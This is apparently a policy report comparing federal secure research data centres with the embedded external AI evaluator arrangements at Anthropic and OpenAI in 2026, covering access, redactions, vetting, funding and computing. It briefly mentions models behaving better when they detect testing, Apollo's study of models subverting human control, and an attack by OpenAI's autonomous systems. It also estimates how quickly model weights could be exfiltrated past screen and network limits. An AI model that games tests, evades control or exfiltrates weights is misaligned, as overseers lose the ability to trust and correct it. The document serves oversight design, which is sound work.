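A developer may try to make a model safe by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that when some of them trained it further on those viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. They could do this because Evo 2's weights are public. A tester who could only send prompts to the original model would have found it weak on human viruses, but would not have learned that someone with the weights could improve it with further training.

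Testers also want to look inside a model because it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. They can look for signs of this in its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Companies often show customers only a summary of that reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testing only the model would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

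Outsiders can also check a company's own evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which the AI company Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had also seen non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

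Companies fear that giving outsiders access to their models could expose the weights and training methods. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for it and without the company's safeguards. A rival could also benefit from learning a training method, which might take only a paragraph to describe.

### Proposals since 2023

In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined the access that safety researchers needed. They proposed special connections for researchers that would offer more than the public version of a model, while the weights stayed with the company. This resembles the remote forms of access that statistical agencies offer.

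In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs access to a model's inner workings and to information about how the company built it, such as its training data and internal test results. They suggested limiting leaks by combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, including letting auditors work on the company's premises. A physical enclave at a statistical agency combines the same three kinds of safeguard.

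Two papers from 2026 refer to secure research environments directly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, call the FSRDCs a "proven model". Their subject is access to social media companies' data, such as records of which posts a platform removed, so they do not propose the centres as a model for testing AI systems. Their claims about the centres, and the estimates they attach to their own proposal, vary in strength:

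| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The FSRDCs have 37 secure locations | Matches the Census Bureau's count in February 2026 |
| They support hundreds of research projects a year | Plausible for projects under way, but the shared federal portal received only 317 applications in 2025 for all routes and agencies |
| Researchers are consistently satisfied with how adequate the data access is | The paper cites no source; in the survey Castro presented, academics gave in-person access 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness |
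| A similar facility for platform data would cost $2–5 million to set up | The authors' scenario estimate |
| It could restore 90–95% of the research possible before platforms restricted access | The authors' scenario estimate |

The proposed design also differs from an FSRDC, where economists look at records on a screen. Researchers would submit code to a protected computing environment and receive only checked results, without seeing the raw data. This is remote execution, so the German system JoSuA would be a closer precedent. One of the proposed tiers would release the products of model training after a person had reviewed the weights. It is hard to see how that review would work, because nobody can tell by reading millions of numbers whether a model has memorised someone's data.

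Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting new data that could enable AI models to design dangerous viruses, and they organise their requirements for research facilities around the Five Safes. Approved researchers would bring their code to the data, and only checked outputs could leave. The facilities would also provide secure access to the specialised chips used for training. Researchers could not take out the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data, much as statistical agencies block tables that reveal one firm's sales.

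Their examples of working facilities come from health research, and they acknowledge that none has been used for large-scale AI training. Their proposal also concerns researchers who build models from dangerous data. An evaluator who tests a company's existing model has a different task, and the companies have looked mainly to banking for precedents.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). Those supervisors investigate the bank that hosts them, whereas researchers at a statistical agency usually study people or organizations other than the agency.

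### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a six-member METR team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

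METR published an assessment on 5 November that shows how much difference redactions can make. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of that period came before the October announcement. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

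METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, but it had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

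Redactions mattered less in two earlier METR reviews. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the change, since evidence on how a company speeds up its research is probably more useful to a competitor than evidence on whether its agents disobey instructions.

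The access still produced findings that Anthropic's public documents would not have supported. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

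Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, so the lack of a veto had some practical value. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. Economists who doubt an FSRDC study can apply to use the same records, though the process is slow. A second evaluator with access to the redacted material could check METR's conclusions, much as the French agency cascad checks economists' results by rerunning their code on confidential data.

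### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. The nonprofit's staff were due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They could use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the raw chain of thought. They could also request more access, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says this access is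 not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI will receive the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but if its staff find a serious problem in one, they can report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information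 but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will use its tools for examining activations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

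Critics object most to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

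### Five features compared

The table sets an FSRDC beside the two AI arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| Feature | FSRDC | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Federal background check and oath | Anthropic chose METR; it wants evaluators with expertise and no shares in the company | OpenAI approves each person after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
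| Approved purpose | A fixed research project that benefits the Census Bureau | Assessing risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Reviewing selected safety tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Controlled terminal | Thin client in a locked room | Company equipment and workspace | Company devices on site |
| Review of what leaves | Staff check every result for disclosure | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
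| Who decides on release | Census Bureau staff or the Disclosure Review Board | METR decides to publish; Anthropic decides on redactions | Transluce controls the text; disputes over redactions can go to OpenAI's executives and the board committee |

The terminals are the most similar feature, since both kinds of host keep the valuable material on their own systems and supply the equipment. Vetting differs mainly in who can apply. The two companies picked their evaluators, while anyone who meets the Census Bureau's published standards can propose a project, so an FSRDC can host a study that no official would have thought to commission.

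AI companies should be wary of copying the rule on approved purpose. An economist can usually manage with the datasets listed in a proposal, but evaluators looking for a company's mistakes may not know in advance which records they need. For this reason, Von Arx values conversations with employees who can point out "blind spots". If an AI company released only results within the approved scope, as the Census Bureau does, evaluators could not publish findings about unexpected dangers.

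The output check is more worth copying. Most of the Census Bureau's rules are public, so a researcher can count the firms behind a figure and predict whether it will pass. Redactions of "non-public information" are much harder for an evaluator to predict, because almost everything inside the company is non-public. The evaluator and the company could agree before the work starts on which categories of information to protect. They might protect the details of training methods and exact computing budgets but allow failure rates and the number of tests.

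They could also adapt the practice of quickly releasing signs and significance levels. A company that objects to publishing an exact figure might agree to a range such as "between one and a half and three times", which would still tell the public something useful.

### When the host is the subject

An AI company that decides what an evaluator can publish about its own models has much to gain from withholding bad news, while the Census Bureau has little to gain from hiding whether small firms create more jobs than large ones. The company can also protect itself earlier, by choosing which models and records the evaluator sees.

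SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any power it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, since more staff or stricter conflict rules would not change that. METR has access by agreement with Anthropic, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to demand records.

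An independent host, such as a government agency or a university, could answer part of this objection by running the facility, approving the evaluators and deciding what they may publish. But moving the weights to that host would give thieves a second target, so it would be safer to leave the weights on the company's servers and give the host control over who gets access and what gets published. The FSRDCs already divide the work between a university that provides the room and a federal agency that keeps the data.

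Companies would probably resist letting outsiders decide which of their secrets to publish. It might reassure them if those outsiders could face prison for disclosing a protected secret, as sworn researchers at the Census Bureau can. A less drastic option would be to let an independent panel settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI's arrangement has a weaker version of this, because the committee that hears Transluce's complaints belongs to the board of the foundation behind the company.

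Funding raises a similar problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc 2026), though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. A levy on all large AI companies, distributed by an independent body, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate.

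### A stolen model works for anyone

If researchers leak ten records from a business survey, the damage is limited to ten firms. But someone who steals a complete set of model weights has the whole model, and the company can't recall it.

The weights are also much harder to carry out than a few records, so a thin client protects them from a camera much better than it protects census records. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An evaluator who filmed the weights as text, with 2,000 bytes on each screen and a new screen every second, would need almost 16 years to copy the model. Coded images could hold more, but even at 100 times the speed, the filming would take about two months without a break.

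The network is a greater danger, because a connection of one gigabit per second could carry the same file in a little over two hours. If the company's servers limited each evaluator to one gigabyte of outgoing data a day, sending the file would take 1,000 days. The limit would rarely hinder legitimate work, because a report and its graphs are much smaller than a gigabyte. Large files of activations could stay on the company's machines, where the evaluator would analyse them.

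None of this stops evaluators from remembering a training method. That risk is greater at AI companies because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete. FSRDC researchers also see the records of rival firms, but few of them later advise one of those firms. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could help if the periods last until the secrets lose their value.

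### Computing power and time

An evaluator needs far more computing power than an economist at an FSRDC. Just loading the trillion-parameter model in the example would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that facilities for large training runs may need special computing clusters or partnerships with big cloud providers.

An evaluator inside the company can use the machines that already run the model, and OpenAI has agreed to cover Transluce's computing costs. But a company short of chips could delay an unwelcome investigation by giving it low priority. A written agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing a fixed amount of computing time by a certain date. If the company failed to provide it, the evaluator could publish the shortfall along with the results.

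New researchers at the FSRDCs wait five or six months before they see any data, and a wait that long would be a much bigger problem for research on AI models. Transluce's entire pilot lasts six weeks. Even with access already in place, METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models 113 days later, and by then a company might have trained their successors.

Britain accredits researchers for five years without tying the accreditation to one project. A shared body could clear a pool of AI evaluators in the same way, before anyone knew which model they would test. This could shorten the wait, because a company that finished a new model would need to agree only on the scope of the tests.

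Permanent teams like METR's at Anthropic save even more time, because they can follow a model through training. But they may also grow close to the people they are assessing. Members of an accredited pool could take turns at each company, but each new member would have to learn the company's systems.
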